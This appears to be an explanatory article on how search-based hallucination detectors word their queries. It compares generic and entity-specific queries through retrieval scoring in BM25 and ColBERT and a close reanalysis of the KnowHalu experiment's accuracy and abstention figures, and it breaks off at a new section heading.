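# Generic and entity-specific search queries in hallucination detection

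## Checking a model's claim by searching for evidence

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, can produce a false statement as fluently as a true one. Researchers call this hallucination. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines it as well-formed text that is factually wrong or unsupported by outside evidence. A hallucination detector is a second program that tries to tell whether the finished answer is false.

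Alansari and Luqman sort detectors into five families, one of which uses search. They find that most published methods instead measure how unsure the model was of its words, or ask it the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Both signals fail when a model is confidently and repeatedly wrong, but an outside source can still expose the error. Search is the usual choice for long, open-ended answers. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) report in *HalluHard* that splitting such answers into small claims and checking each one has become standard, and that most work still uses one search-based tool, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator). SAFE runs five Google searches per claim, and a language model writes each query based on the earlier results.

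A hallucination detector that searches for evidence has to turn a doubtful claim into a search query. The query can repeat the doubtful part of the claim or leave it out.

### From an answer to a verdict

In *KnowHalu*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) built a search-based detector of the same name and tested different ways of wording its queries. In their example, a user asks who composed the score for the 1977 space film in which Luke Skywalker first appears, and the model answers that Joy Williams composed the score for *Star Wars*. The correct answer is John Williams.

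The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) divides search-based detection into extracting claims, retrieving evidence and classifying each claim as true or false. A claim is a single checkable statement, here "Joy Williams composed the score for *Star Wars*". *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how detectors and their benchmarks fit together, treats extraction as part of the detector because the way a program splits an answer determines what it will check. Splitting an answer badly can also create errors. Fan and colleagues stopped checking computer code claim by claim because a function defined earlier in the same answer comes back as "not found" when searched for in isolation.

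The next step is to write a query that tests the composer's name, which is a hallucinated detail because it is false. An entity-specific query includes the name: "Did Joy Williams compose the score for 'Star Wars'?" A generic query leaves it out and asks for it: "Who composed the score for 'Star Wars'?" Zhang and colleagues call these the specific and the general query. The generic query still includes the film title, because without it there would be nothing to search for. The title could also be wrong, so KnowHalu confirms that *Star Wars* is the 1977 film with Luke Skywalker before checking the composer.

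A retriever then ranks documents or passages by how well they match the query and returns the best few. In its main question-answering tests, KnowHalu retrieves two Wikipedia passages per query. Another call to a language model extracts the relevant facts from these passages, or returns a note that no specific information is available.

Finally, a judge, again a language model, compares the claim with the search results. KnowHalu's judge returns "incorrect" if the evidence conflicts with the answer, "correct" if it confirms every detail, and "inconclusive" if it does neither, which amounts to an abstention. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (November 2026) describes a pipeline with the same three outcomes, which it calls supported, refuted and unverifiable. Its judge labels each claim and attaches the passage it relied on and a one-line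 reason.

Some detectors have no such third option. The benchmark *HalluScan* (2026) includes a search-based method that retrieves five passages per claim. It multiplies each passage's relevance to the claim by the probability that the passage implies the claim, and keeps the highest product as the claim's evidence score. An answer's hallucination score is one minus the average evidence score of its claims. A claim that the sources refute and a claim for which the search found nothing useful both have evidence scores near zero, so a true statement with bad search results looks like a hallucination.

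### Wrong real entities and invented names

The claim that Joy Williams wrote the music for *Star Wars* contains a wrong real entity, a name that refers to something real but does not belong in the claim. At least two well-known Americans, a singer and a novelist, are named Joy Williams, and neither wrote the music.

An invented name refers to nothing. Fan and colleagues give the example of a model that tells a programmer to install pandas-pro, a made-up software package whose name is based on that of the real package pandas. Titles of nonexistent papers are also invented names.

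Published research makes similar but not identical distinctions. Alansari and Luqman separate factual contradiction (such as naming Dammam, rather than Riyadh, as the capital of Saudi Arabia) from factual fabrication (such as describing a Sarah Collins who travelled to Mars). Their fabrication category covers invented events as well as invented names. FAVA-Bench, one of the test sets that Belikova and Rykov review, has separate labels for "Entity" and "Invented" errors. Many other benchmarks record only whether an answer is hallucinated, so they can't be used to compare a detector's performance on the two kinds of error.

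Joy Williams has real pages about her, but their accurate statements may concern things other than the claim being checked. If a search finds no page for a package, that may itself be evidence that the model invented it. A detector cannot tell from the name alone whether it is checking a real entity or an invented one.

### Counting hits, false alarms and abstentions

Two rates describe how well a detector works. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of hallucinated answers that it flags. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of correct answers that it accepts. An abstention counts as neither flagging nor accepting, so it lowers the TPR if the answer is hallucinated and the TNR if the answer is correct.

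Take 100 hallucinated and 100 correct answers, and two made-up detectors:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated answers: flagged / accepted / inconclusive | 60 / 25 / 15 | 70 / 20 / 10 |
| Correct answers: accepted / flagged / inconclusive | 70 / 20 / 10 | 60 / 28 / 12 |
| TPR | 60% | 70% |
| TNR | 70% | 60% |
| Average accuracy | 65% | 65% |

A and B have the same average accuracy, which is the mean of the two rates, but B catches ten more of every 100 errors and accepts ten fewer of every 100 correct answers. The number of answers this affects depends on how often the model hallucinates in practice, which a test set split half and half does not reflect. Among 1,000 answers of which 50 are hallucinated, B would catch 35 errors and accept 570 correct answers, while A would catch 30 errors and accept 665 correct answers.

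Real detectors with similar average accuracy can also make very different errors. Zhang and colleagues tested detectors on 500 correct and 500 hallucinated summaries of news articles. GPT-4, prompted to judge the summaries directly, flagged 43.0% of the hallucinated ones and accepted 83.0% of the correct ones. KnowHalu, using a much smaller model and with the source text rewritten as short subject–relation–object statements, flagged 80.2% and accepted 45.4%. Their averages were nearly equal, at 63.0% and 62.8%, although GPT-4 missed more than half of the hallucinated summaries and KnowHalu rejected more than half of the correct ones.

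Abstentions distort the average in another way. Detector A left 25 answers undecided. Random guesses on those answers would have been right about half the time, raising its average accuracy from 65% to roughly 71% without making it any better at detecting hallucinations. Zhang and colleagues fairly make this complaint about rival detectors that have to answer yes or no even when the retrieved text does not settle the matter. It is also a reason to look at abstention rates separately, because a detector that finds better passages may improve mainly by giving verdicts on answers it would otherwise have marked "inconclusive".

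### How much depends on the search

Adding search to a detector usually helps. In *Knowledge-Grounded Detection of Factual Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Ceccarelli, Raganato and Viviani (2025) tested two kinds of detector with and without Google results. The first was a small Llama model (3 billion parameters) that judged the answer after seeing one, five or ten worked examples. The second was SelfCheckGPT, which generates several new answers to the same question and compares them with the one being tested. They used three versions of it, each with a different method of comparison. Running these six setups on three datasets gave 18 comparisons between detection with and without search. Search raised accuracy in 13, lowered it in 3 and made no difference in 2. The largest gain was 11 percentage points, and the best accuracy overall was 71%.

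Ceccarelli and colleagues suggest that weak retrieval caused the three drops. Their system read only the first page that Google returned, and some sites blocked it. That may be right, but with 100 questions per dataset the drops come to one or two answers each, which chance could easily produce. The absolute scores say little about detectors built on current models. Nor does the comparison test the wording of queries, since the system appears to have searched with the user's question in every case. (A reader who goes to the original should know that "positive" there means a factual answer, the reverse of KnowHalu's usage.)

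Stronger evidence of how much retrieval matters comes from automated fact-checking, a related field in which the claims come mostly from people rather than language models. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) changed only the evidence given to the judge model. When they replaced the retrieved documents with the evidence that human annotators had attached to each claim, the accuracy of two Llama models rose by 14 to 22 percentage points across four datasets.

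They then repeated the comparison with a much stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.8, on 63 claims from the open web. Its accuracy was 87.3% with the annotators' evidence, 81.0% with no evidence, and only 38.1% with passages from a simple word-matching retriever. A second round of searching, for claims on which the judge requested one, raised accuracy only to 47.6%. On 55 social-media posts about climate, the differences were much smaller: 70.9% with the annotators' evidence, 69.1% with none, and 60.0% with retrieved passages. These samples are small, and the 81.0% accuracy without evidence suggests that the model had already learned many of the open-web claims in training. Still, the model and prompt were the same, so the 49-point gap between the annotators' evidence and the retrieved passages is hard to attribute to anything but the evidence.

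In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), language models that had to output only a verdict on biomedical claims scored 0.331 on average from the claim alone, 0.343 with articles retrieved from the PubMed database and 0.648 with reference evidence. Retrieval raised the average score slightly, but by far less than the reference evidence did.

Bad passages can make the verdict wrong in either direction. Fan and colleagues describe how this happens in SAFE, which uses only the short snippets on a search results page. If the supporting sentence is deeper in the document, in a table or a footnote, the judge may reject a true claim. If a snippet is loosely worded, it may seem to support a false one. In their test of about 120 claims from answers to research questions, SAFE agreed with human annotators 81.8% of the time on whether a cited source supported the claim, compared with 87.9% for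 a judge that could open the full text.

These figures come from different tasks and measures, and Belikova and Rykov warn against ranking detectors by scores from different benchmarks. Comparisons within each study are safer, and most of them show that results depend heavily on the text the judge is given, which depends partly on the query.

### Why the checker cannot simply pick the right query

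Whether a query should include the name in the model's answer depends on whether the name is correct, which the detector can't tell in advance. Including a wrong name, such as "Joy Williams", risks contaminated retrieval, meaning results that are irrelevant or misleading because the query contained a hallucinated detail. But if the model had answered "John Williams", including the name would help, since a passage that mentions both the composer and the film would confirm the claim. Zhang and colleagues designed their two query forms around this observation.

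The detector has to word its query before it retrieves any evidence about whether the name in the answer is right, so it applies the same policy to correct and hallucinated answers. Always including the name may help with correct answers and hurt with hallucinated ones, and always omitting it may do the opposite, so average accuracy can hide the effects of either rule.

A detector can reduce the problem by searching with both the generic and the entity-specific query and merging the passages, but this requires a second search and gives the judge a more mixed set of passages. It can also drop from the query only the words to which the answering model assigned low confidence. This works to the extent that those are the words that should be dropped, but a model can assign high confidence to a wrong name.

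## How a wrong name redirects a search

In an appendix to *KnowHalu*, Zhang and colleagues list the top two Wikipedia passages their retriever found for each of several queries, which contained a correct detail, a wrong detail or neither. The queries covered two facts: where diplomats signed the Peace of Westphalia, the treaties that ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648, and who composed the score for *Star Wars*.

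| Query | First passage from | Second passage from |
|---|---|---|
| Was the Peace of Westphalia signed in Münster and Osnabrück, Germany? | Peace of Westphalia | Peace of Westphalia |
| Was the Peace of Westphalia signed in Peking, China? | Sino-Portuguese Treaty of Peking | Sino-Portuguese Treaty of Peking |
| Where was the Peace of Westphalia signed? | Peace of Westphalia | Breitenbach, Rhineland-Palatinate |
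| Did John Williams compose the score for "Star Wars"? | Star Wars: The Rise of Skywalker (soundtrack) | Star Wars (soundtrack) |
| Did Christopher Nolan compose the score for "Star Wars"? | List of awards and nominations received by Ludwig Göransson | Tales of the Jedi (TV series) |
| Who composed the score for "Star Wars"? | Star Wars (soundtrack) | Music of Star Wars |

When the query includes "Peking", both retrieved passages describe how Portugal and China negotiated a treaty of friendship and commerce in 1887. Neither mentions Westphalia, so a judge that reads only these two passages cannot refute the claim and can at best abstain. The generic query retrieves the right article, which mentions Osnabrück and Münster in its opening lines. Its second result, about a German village, also mentions both cities.

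Christopher Nolan is a film director. The first passage for his name says the composer Ludwig Göransson worked with him on the film *Tenet*. The second lists five people who wrote additional music for an animated *Star Wars* series, including Nolan Markey. Neither passage says who composed the score for the 1977 film, but the first result of the generic query names John Williams.

The examples do not support the other half of Zhang and colleagues' argument, that naming a correct detail helps to confirm it. The top-ranked passage for both generic queries contained the correct answer. For the query that named John Williams, the soundtrack of a later sequel ranked above that of the original film.

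The authors chose the six queries to "subjectively demonstrate" the difference, so these examples cannot show how often a wrong name misleads the search. The effect probably also depends on which wrong name the query contains. A query with the name Joy Williams might still have found the soundtrack article, because she shares a surname with the right composer.

### Why a rare word counts for so much

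The effect is easiest to see in BM25, a formula for ranking documents by the words they share with a query. It dates from the 1980s and 1990s, and researchers still use it as a baseline. For a query Q and a passage D, it adds up one term for each query word q:

score(D, Q) = Σ IDF(q) × f(q, D) × (k₁ + 1) / [ f(q, D) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |D| / avgdl) ]

Here f(q, D) is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, |D| is the passage's length in words, and avgdl is the average passage length in the collection. The constant k₁, usually between 1.2 and 2.0, limits how much a passage gains by repeating a word, and b, usually about 0.75, limits how much it gains by being long. For a passage of average length with k₁ = 1.2, everything after IDF(q) equals 1 if the word occurs once and 1.38 if it occurs twice, and it never exceeds 2.2.

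IDF, short for inverse document frequency, measures how rare the word is. If n of the N passages in the collection contain it, then

IDF(q) = ln[ (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) + 1 ],

which is close to ln(N/n) for any word that occurs in more than a handful of passages.

Suppose the query is "Nolan composed score Star Wars" and the collection has 10 million passages. One candidate passage is about the *Star Wars* soundtrack, and the other is about the music of a Nolan film. Both have average length, and each matching word occurs once, so each passage's retrieval score is the sum of its matching words' IDF values. The numbers are illustrative.

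| Query word | Passages containing it | IDF | *Star Wars* passage | Nolan passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| composed | 200,000 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| score | 500,000 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Star | 500,000 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Wars | 200,000 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 0 |
| Nolan | 1,000 | 9.2 | 0 | 9.2 |
| **Total** | | | **13.8** | **16.1** |

"Nolan" outweighs "Star" and "Wars" together, so the wrong passage ranks first. Without the name, the *Star Wars* passage scores 13.8 and the wrong one 6.9. If "Nolan" were common enough to occur in more than 10,000 passages, the *Star Wars* passage would rank higher even with the name in the query. A wrong real entity therefore does the most harm when it is rare in the collection but has a few pages about it that also match other words in the query.

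An invented name that appears in no passage, however, does not affect the BM25 ranking. Its IDF is as high as it can be (about 16.8 in this collection), but f(q, D) is zero for every passage, so the name adds nothing to any score. The entity-specific query therefore works like a generic one.

This holds only if the invented word itself is new, but many invented names consist of real words. A search program that splits text at hyphens would split the made-up package name pandas-pro into "pandas" and "pro", and pages about the real pandas package would match the first half. The title of a nonexistent paper may consist entirely of common technical terms that occur in real papers.

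### Matching by meaning

Most newer retrievers compare meanings as well as words. A dense retriever uses a language model to turn the query and every passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, then ranks passages by how close their embeddings are to the query's. *Fact or Facsimile?* (Wu, Zeng and Ding, 2025) describes the usual training method, which moves each question's embedding towards passages that answer it and away from unrelated ones. This lets the retriever find an answer that shares few words with the question.

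In a dense retriever, a name that occurs nowhere in the collection still affects the ranking because it changes the query's embedding. Some passage is always closest to that embedding, however poor the match. The survey *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) explains that an embedding often captures what type of thing a question asks for, such as a place, but doesn't separate one entity from similar ones. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) adds that dense retrievers do far worse than BM25 on simple questions about entities, and mainly handle entities that were common in their training data. Both papers base these findings on the same benchmark, EntityQuestions. A query about a made-up town would therefore probably return passages about real towns, and the results would not show that the collection has no page about the made-up one.

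KnowHalu's retriever, ColBERTv2, works differently again. ColBERT keeps a separate embedding for each token, meaning a word or part of a word. It compares each query token with every token in the passage, keeps the best match, and adds up these best matches:

s(q, d) = Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(Eqᵢ, Edⱼ)

Eqᵢ is the embedding of the i-th query token, and Edⱼ is the embedding of the j-th passage token. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. *ColBERT* (2020), the paper that introduced the method, reports that rankings got worse when the best match was replaced with the average over all the passage's tokens.

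This scoring rule probably explains the Peking result. In a passage on the Sino-Portuguese treaty, "signed" and "Peking" have exact matches, "China" matches "Chinese", and "Peace" is close to words such as "treaty" and "friendship". Only "Westphalia" lacks a good match, and it still gets some credit for the closest word available. In the passage on the Peace of Westphalia, neither "Peking" nor "China" has a good match.

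Formal, Piwowarski and Clinchant (2020), in *A White Box Analysis of ColBERT*, measured how much each query word affects ColBERT's ranking. For each of 400 queries, they used a slightly simplified ColBERT to re-rank up to 1,000 BM25 results, then removed the contribution of one word at a time and compared the new ranking with the old. Removing a rare word usually changed the ranking more than removing a common one (the correlation between a word's IDF and the similarity of the two rankings was −0.4).

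Rare words also depended more on exact matches. In a query about the causes of left ventricular hypertrophy, matching the exact word in the passage instead of a similar one added 1.62 to the score for "hypertrophy" and only 0.11 for "of". Across all query words, this gain correlated with IDF at 0.667. *An Analysis on Matching Mechanisms and Token Pruning for Late-interaction Models* (2024) likewise found that rare tokens contribute most to ColBERT's scores.

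Names tend to be rare, so ColBERT has much the same weakness as BM25 here. But Formal and colleagues found that the link between a word's rarity and its effect on the ranking was less regular for words with an IDF above 8, a range that includes many names. Training had still strengthened ColBERT's reliance on exact matches for those words.

A wrong name in a query may also lead ColBERT to search for terms related to that name. *Semantic Search for Information Retrieval* (2025) explains that ColBERT pads queries with placeholder tokens, which can come to represent related terms, such as "Fourth of July" in a query about American Independence Day.

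### A search for the word "hallucination"

Zhang and colleagues also show a complete run of WikiChat, a chatbot that checks its own replies against Wikipedia. They adapted it into a hallucination detector to compare with KnowHalu, which uses the same retrieval system. The question was who directed the 2007 film featuring the actress Jin Ji-hee, and the answer being checked was Kim Pil-sung. The language model's reply was that this answer was a hallucination and that there was no record of such a film by that director. WikiChat split the reply into two claims and searched for evidence on each.

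The first claim was that the answer provided was "a result of hallucination". The search returned Wikipedia articles on chronic hallucinatory psychosis and tactile hallucination. The claim did not include the name of a film, actress or director, and "hallucination" was its only distinctive word.

The second claim included the name Kim Pil-sung, yet its top result was the page of Yim Pil-sung. The passage describes *Hansel and Gretel*, a 2007 film with Jin Ji-hee in the cast. The search found this evidence, which a detector needs, despite the wrong name, presumably because half of the director's name and all of the actress's name were correct. WikiChat still failed to use it. It marked as refuted the claim that no such film existed, and finally replied that it could find no relevant information about the director.

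The retriever's scores would not have revealed the problem, because the two articles on hallucinations scored 20.4 and 20.2, close to the 21.9 and 21.8 of the two film passages. WikiChat's designers built it to check statements about the world, but here it had to check a statement about an answer, which is partly why it retrieved the psychosis articles. Those articles show how the retriever treats a distinctive word, but they also make WikiChat a weak baseline for KnowHalu.

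### When passages with the right words beat the answer

A retriever can also fail when every name in the query is correct. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) built pairs of passages for 250 questions, such as "Who is the publisher of Assassin's Creed Unity?" For this question, one passage repeated the game's name and mentioned its mixed reviews but did not name the publisher. The other included the answer, Ubisoft, with four unrelated sentences on each side.

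All eight retrievers almost always scored the passage without the answer higher. ColBERTv2 scored the passage with the answer higher in 7.6% of pairs, and ReasonIR-8B, a much larger model, did so in 8.0%. The other six did so in between 0.4% and 2.4% of pairs. Random choice would give 50%.

The test deliberately combined several known weaknesses. The passage without the answer was also shorter and had the name at the start, so the results do not isolate the effect of matching names. Separate tests by Fayyaz and colleagues come closer to isolating it. When both passages contained the answer, retrievers gave a higher score to the one that spelled the name as the query did, such as "Seyhun" rather than "Houshang Seyhoun". Adding sentences that repeated the name also raised the score.

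The question about the game's publisher counts as a generic query here. Leaving a doubtful publisher's name out of the query would remove one source of misleading passages, but pages that merely repeat the game's name would still compete with the page that has the answer.

Some systems add a re-ranker, a second model that re-sorts the first results and usually needs more compute. *Language Model Re-rankers are Steered by Lexical Similarities* (Hagström, Nie and colleagues, 2025) compares six re-rankers with BM25. On ordinary questions answered from Wikipedia, GPT-4o put a relevant passage first 85% of the time and BM25 46%. On DRUID, a dataset that pairs fact-checked claims with passages from the internet, BM25 reached 66% and the six re-rankers between 65% and 73%. All six re-rankers' rankings there were closer to BM25's than to the human labels.

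The task in DRUID is much closer to hallucination detection, so this is a reason not to assume that a more expensive model will fix a bad set of results. A better prompt can help, however. With a prompt rewritten for fact-checking, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, rose from 73% to 83% on DRUID and agreed more with the human labels than with BM25.

Retrievers are also poor at telling a true sentence from a nearly identical false one. Wu and colleagues gave models the start of a text and four possible continuations, three of which contained a small error, such as "Wireless Bill" for "Telegraph Bill". Language models picked the true one 60–70% of the time. Retrievers built from those models mostly scored 25–35%, compared with 25% for guessing.

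The best retriever's accuracy was 33.3%. It was still 26.6% when Wu and colleagues added 996 continuations from other questions, so most of the retriever's errors came from the three near-copies. After they reworded the true continuations to look less like the query, its accuracy on questions it had previously answered correctly fell to about 30%. Retrievers aren't trained to judge truth, and the test mainly confirms that they don't, so if a collection contains a true and a false version of the same sentence, the judge has to tell them apart.

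### Expected answers

Even a query with no answer in it can pull the search towards a particular answer. Dense retrievers start out as language models, which have already learned many facts. In *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) tested whether this knowledge affects the ranking. For one question, which asks for Mukul Roy's country of citizenship, they compared the scores of two sentences that were identical except that one named India (the recorded answer) and the other named Bulgaria.

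They tested eight retrievers on 1,000 questions each, choosing questions for which the retriever's own language model rated the recorded answer as more likely. If the retriever used only the person and the relation, each sentence would score higher half the time. The sentence with the expected answer scored higher between 62.5% and 94.6% of the time.

In a harder version of the test, the sentence containing the expected answer was off topic. For a question about citizenship, for example, the retrievers had to rank "Mukul Roy died in India" against "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria". They still ranked the off-topic sentence higher in 36.6% to 65.0% of cases. For seven of the eight retrievers, the size of the effect varied, in most of the relations tested, with how strongly the model expected the answer.

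This bias often helps a hallucination detector. If the retriever already associates the Peace of Westphalia with Münster, a generic query is more likely to find the page that refutes "Peking". The bias is harmful when the expected answer is out of date, or when the retriever and the model under test have learned the same popular mistake. The percentages come from template sentences and from questions that Avigad and colleagues selected based on the model's expectations, so they do not measure how often this happens in ordinary searches.

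### Whether rewriting the query helps

Many search systems have a language model rewrite the query before retrieval. *Masking or Mitigating?* (Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the passage pairs of Fayyaz and colleagues with six retrievers, including ColBERTv2. It measured each bias by a t-statistic, which is larger the more consistently the retriever favours one kind of passage. Simple rewriting cut the average t-statistic from 8.72 to 4.02. ColBERTv2 had the largest remaining bias, at 5.03.

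The improvement nearly vanished when the biases acted together. Goyal and colleagues report that, on pairs like the one about Assassin's Creed, three retrievers chose the passage with the answer in 0.0%, 0.8% and 2.0% of cases with the original query, and in 0.0%, 0.8% and 3.6% after rewriting. The rewriting had mostly changed the syntax of the queries. According to Goyal and colleagues, this made the scores noisier, which lowers a t-statistic without making the retriever less sensitive to shared words. The correlation between the score and word overlap rose by 7%.

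A method called HyDE raised the three results to 2.8%, 4.0% and 20.0%. It has a language model write an imaginary passage that answers the question, then searches for real passages that resemble it. The best result, 26.0%, came from first training the language model on the article from which the pair had been made. A detector could not do that, because its search is meant to find that article. HyDE could also bring a wrong name back into the search, because the imaginary passage may contain a new hallucinated detail.

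None of these methods tests the effect of making an entity-specific query generic by removing a particular name. A claim turned into an open question can still contain the name. In *Beyond Semantic Relevance*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) deliberately write questions that ask for the right thing but contain a false assumption. They change "Who painted the Mona Lisa?" to "In Michelangelo's portrait that we call the Mona Lisa, who did the painting?"

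Liu and colleagues search with both versions. If a language model never reaches the correct answer using passages from the second search, they treat those passages as misleading examples and use them to train a re-ranker that favours passages strong enough to correct the false assumption. A simpler option for a detector that writes its own queries is to check that the doubtful name appears nowhere in the generic query, including its background description.

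## The KnowHalu experiment on correct and hallucinated answers

Zhang and colleagues measured how much wrong names in queries, such as "Peking", worsen a detector's performance. They had KnowHalu check 1,000 correct and 1,000 hallucinated answers once with entity-specific queries, once with generic queries, and once with both kinds combined. The paper dates from April 2024, and they presented a revised version at a 2025 workshop of ICLR, a machine learning conference.

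KnowHalu caught more of the hallucinated answers with generic queries, accepted more of the correct ones with entity-specific queries, and had the best average accuracy with the two combined. Zhang and colleagues attribute these results to what each search finds, but their tables only partly support that. Although most of the combined queries' lead comes from the extra passages they retrieve, much of the difference between generic and entity-specific queries remains when both get the same passages.

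### The answers being checked

The answers come from *HaluEval* (2023), a public benchmark. Li, Cheng and colleagues took 10,000 questions with known answers from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require several facts, and had ChatGPT write two false answers to each and choose the more plausible one. ChatGPT was instructed to make the false answer at most about five words longer than the correct one. Zhang and colleagues drew 1,000 of these questions at random, each with its correct and false answer.

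One question asks for the political party of the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972. The right answer is "Conservative" and the false one is "Labour Party". In another, the false answer gives U.S. Highway 70 instead of U.S. Highway 60 as the road that provides access to Zilpo Road in Kentucky. Both false answers name real entities, but these are much closer to the right ones than Peking is to Westphalia. A query about Highway 70 and Zilpo Road still contains the rare word "Zilpo" and will probably find the right page. Wrong names in HaluEval may therefore lead a search to the wrong page less often than the hand-picked examples suggest.

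Many of the false answers may not contain a wrong name, because Li and colleagues also told ChatGPT to misread questions, to answer too broadly or too narrowly, and to draw faulty inferences. KnowHalu tries to catch some of these answers before it searches. A language model extracts the item the question asked for, and if the answer contains no such item (as when "European languages" answers a question about the main language of Barcelona), KnowHalu flags it. With combined queries, this check raised the TPR from 52.1% to 68.1% in one version of the system and from 53.4% to 68.2% in another, while lowering the TNR by less than two points. So roughly 15 points of the TPRs below come from a step that involves no query. The check is the same for all three query forms, so it cannot explain the differences between them, but it makes those differences smaller because the answers it flags never reach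 a search.

The labels may also contain errors, because only ChatGPT itself filtered the false answers used here. Human annotators labelled a separate HaluEval set of ordinary ChatGPT responses. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the false answers depends on how well ChatGPT followed a complicated instruction.

### How the queries differ

Zhang and colleagues ran the comparison with Starling-7B, a small open model from 2023. Its prompt contains the question, the answer and eight worked examples. The model writes a short thought about what to check, then a query, and receives facts from the search before writing the next query. It stops as soon as it finds an error.

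For combined queries, the prompt asks for a question in the form "Did (entity from the answer) do (action/question's focus)?", followed by a generic version in brackets. To test one type of query alone, Zhang and colleagues deleted the other from the prompt.

The specific and generic queries do not differ at every step. In one worked example, the question is who wrote the novel behind the film with Meryl Streep's most acclaimed performance, and the answer to check is William Styron. Neither names the film, so there is no doubtful name to repeat in the "specific" query at the first step. That query is about which film Streep gave the performance in, and the generic version in brackets only rewords it. The two forms differ only at the third step, where the specific query is "Did William Styron write the novel 'Sophie's Choice'?" and the generic one is "Who wrote the novel 'Sophie's Choice'?"

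The query also matters after the search, because the prompt for extracting facts includes it alongside the passages. The model writes the facts either as ordinary text or as triplets, such as (John Williams, composed, "Star Wars" score). The judge's prompt then contains the queries and the extracted facts, but not the passages. Changing a query's wording can therefore alter which passages the search returns, which facts the model extracts from them, and how the judge interprets those facts.

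### More errors caught, fewer correct answers accepted

These are the results with Wikipedia search, with the top two passages for each query. All figures are percentages.

| Queries | Facts given as | TPR | Undecided, hallucinated | TNR | Undecided, correct | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-specific | Triplets | 57.4 | 19.8 | 64.1 | 18.6 | 60.75 |
| Entity-specific | Text | 66.0 | 11.5 | 64.9 | 10.7 | 65.45 |
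| Generic | Triplets | 65.6 | 15.5 | 58.7 | 18.9 | 62.15 |
| Generic | Text | 70.4 | 10.6 | 60.7 | 15.9 | 65.55 |
| Combined | Triplets | 68.1 | 9.0 | 65.6 | 12.0 | 66.85 |
| Combined | Text | 68.2 | 5.3 | 69.9 | 8.2 | 69.05 |

The two TPRs for generic queries can be calculated from the other columns as twice the average accuracy minus the TNR. For text, this gives 2 × 65.55 − 60.7 = 70.4. Both values match those in a copy of Zhang and colleagues' table on the blog of Maxim, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI systems.

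With text, switching from entity-specific to generic queries raised the TPR by 4.4 points and lowered the TNR by 4.2. Average accuracy hardly changed, going from 65.45% to 65.55%. With triplets, the same switch raised the TPR by 8.2 points and lowered the TNR by 5.4.

Some of this could be chance. For 1,000 answers, a rate near 65% has a standard error of √(0.65 × 0.35 / 1,000), or 1.5 percentage points. If the runs were independent, the difference between two such rates would have a standard error of about 2.1 points, and chance alone would produce a difference above 4.2 points only one time in twenty. The triplet differences are larger than that, while the text differences are close to 4.2 points. The combined shift is harder to explain by chance, because the TPR gain and the TNR loss add up to 8.6 points with text and 13.6 with triplets, each with a standard error of about 3. All conditions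 used the same questions, which probably makes the true margins of error narrower, but calculating them would require the verdict on each answer.

Combined queries had the best average in both versions, beating the better single form by 3.5 points with text and 4.7 points with triplets. These leads are also larger than chance would easily produce.

### Abstentions and wrong verdicts

KnowHalu's wrong verdicts are the answers it did not judge correctly, minus its abstentions. The last column below shows how often KnowHalu was right when it gave a verdict.

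| Queries | Facts given as | Hallucinated answers accepted | Correct answers flagged | Verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-specific | Triplets | 22.8 | 17.3 | 75.2 |
| Entity-specific | Text | 22.5 | 24.4 | 73.6 |
| Generic | Triplets | 18.9 | 22.4 | 75.1 |
| Generic | Text | 19.0 | 23.4 | 75.6 |
| Combined | Triplets | 22.9 | 22.4 | 74.7 |
| Combined | Text | 26.5 | 21.9 | 74.0 |

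With triplets, entity-specific queries left 19.8% of hallucinated answers undecided, against 15.5% for generic queries. Such a difference would be expected if a wrong name in the query mainly brought back useless passages. With text, the gap was under one point, and most of the generic queries' advantage came from accepting fewer hallucinated answers (19.0% against 22.5%). Irrelevant passages could cause such acceptances, but so could a question that already contains the wrong answer.

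Generic queries also had a lower TNR for different reasons in the two versions. With text, they produced slightly fewer false alarms than entity-specific queries. Their TNR was lower only because they left 15.9% of the correct answers undecided, compared with 10.7% for entity-specific queries. With triplets, both query types left about the same share of correct answers undecided, but generic queries produced five percentage points more false alarms.

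Suppose that 50 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated and that the detector performs as it did with text. Generic queries would catch 35 errors instead of 33 and raise 222 false alarms instead of 232. They would also accept 40 fewer correct answers and leave about 49 more undecided. Whether catching two more errors is worth that depends on what happens to undecided answers. Having a person review them takes some time, but a system that withholds every answer it cannot confirm would lose many correct ones.

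Combined queries reduced abstentions without making the verdicts more reliable. Between 73.6% and 75.6% of verdicts were right in each of the six rows, and neither combined row had the highest share. With text, combined queries accepted 26.5% of the hallucinated answers, more than any other setting. If KnowHalu had guessed at random on every undecided answer, the lead of combined queries over generic ones would shrink from 3.5 points to 0.25 with text, and from 4.7 to 1.35 with triplets.

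Zhang and colleagues take the higher accuracy and lower abstention rate as a sign of "more accurate and relevant knowledge retrieval". But better passages should also have made the verdicts more reliable, and their reliability did not improve. The additional verdicts are still useful, since a detector that often abstains leaves more answers for someone else to check.

The higher abstention rate with triplets may partly reflect how Zhang and colleagues wrote the prompts. In the triplet prompt's example about *Sophie's Choice*, one passage refers to Styron's "position" in "the writing of this novel". Most readers would take this as confirmation that he wrote it, but the sample answer says that no specific information is available. The corresponding example for text uses a different passage, which does not mention Styron, so abstaining there is reasonable. A model that imitates the triplet example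 will sometimes abstain when it has the evidence it needs.

### Twice as many passages

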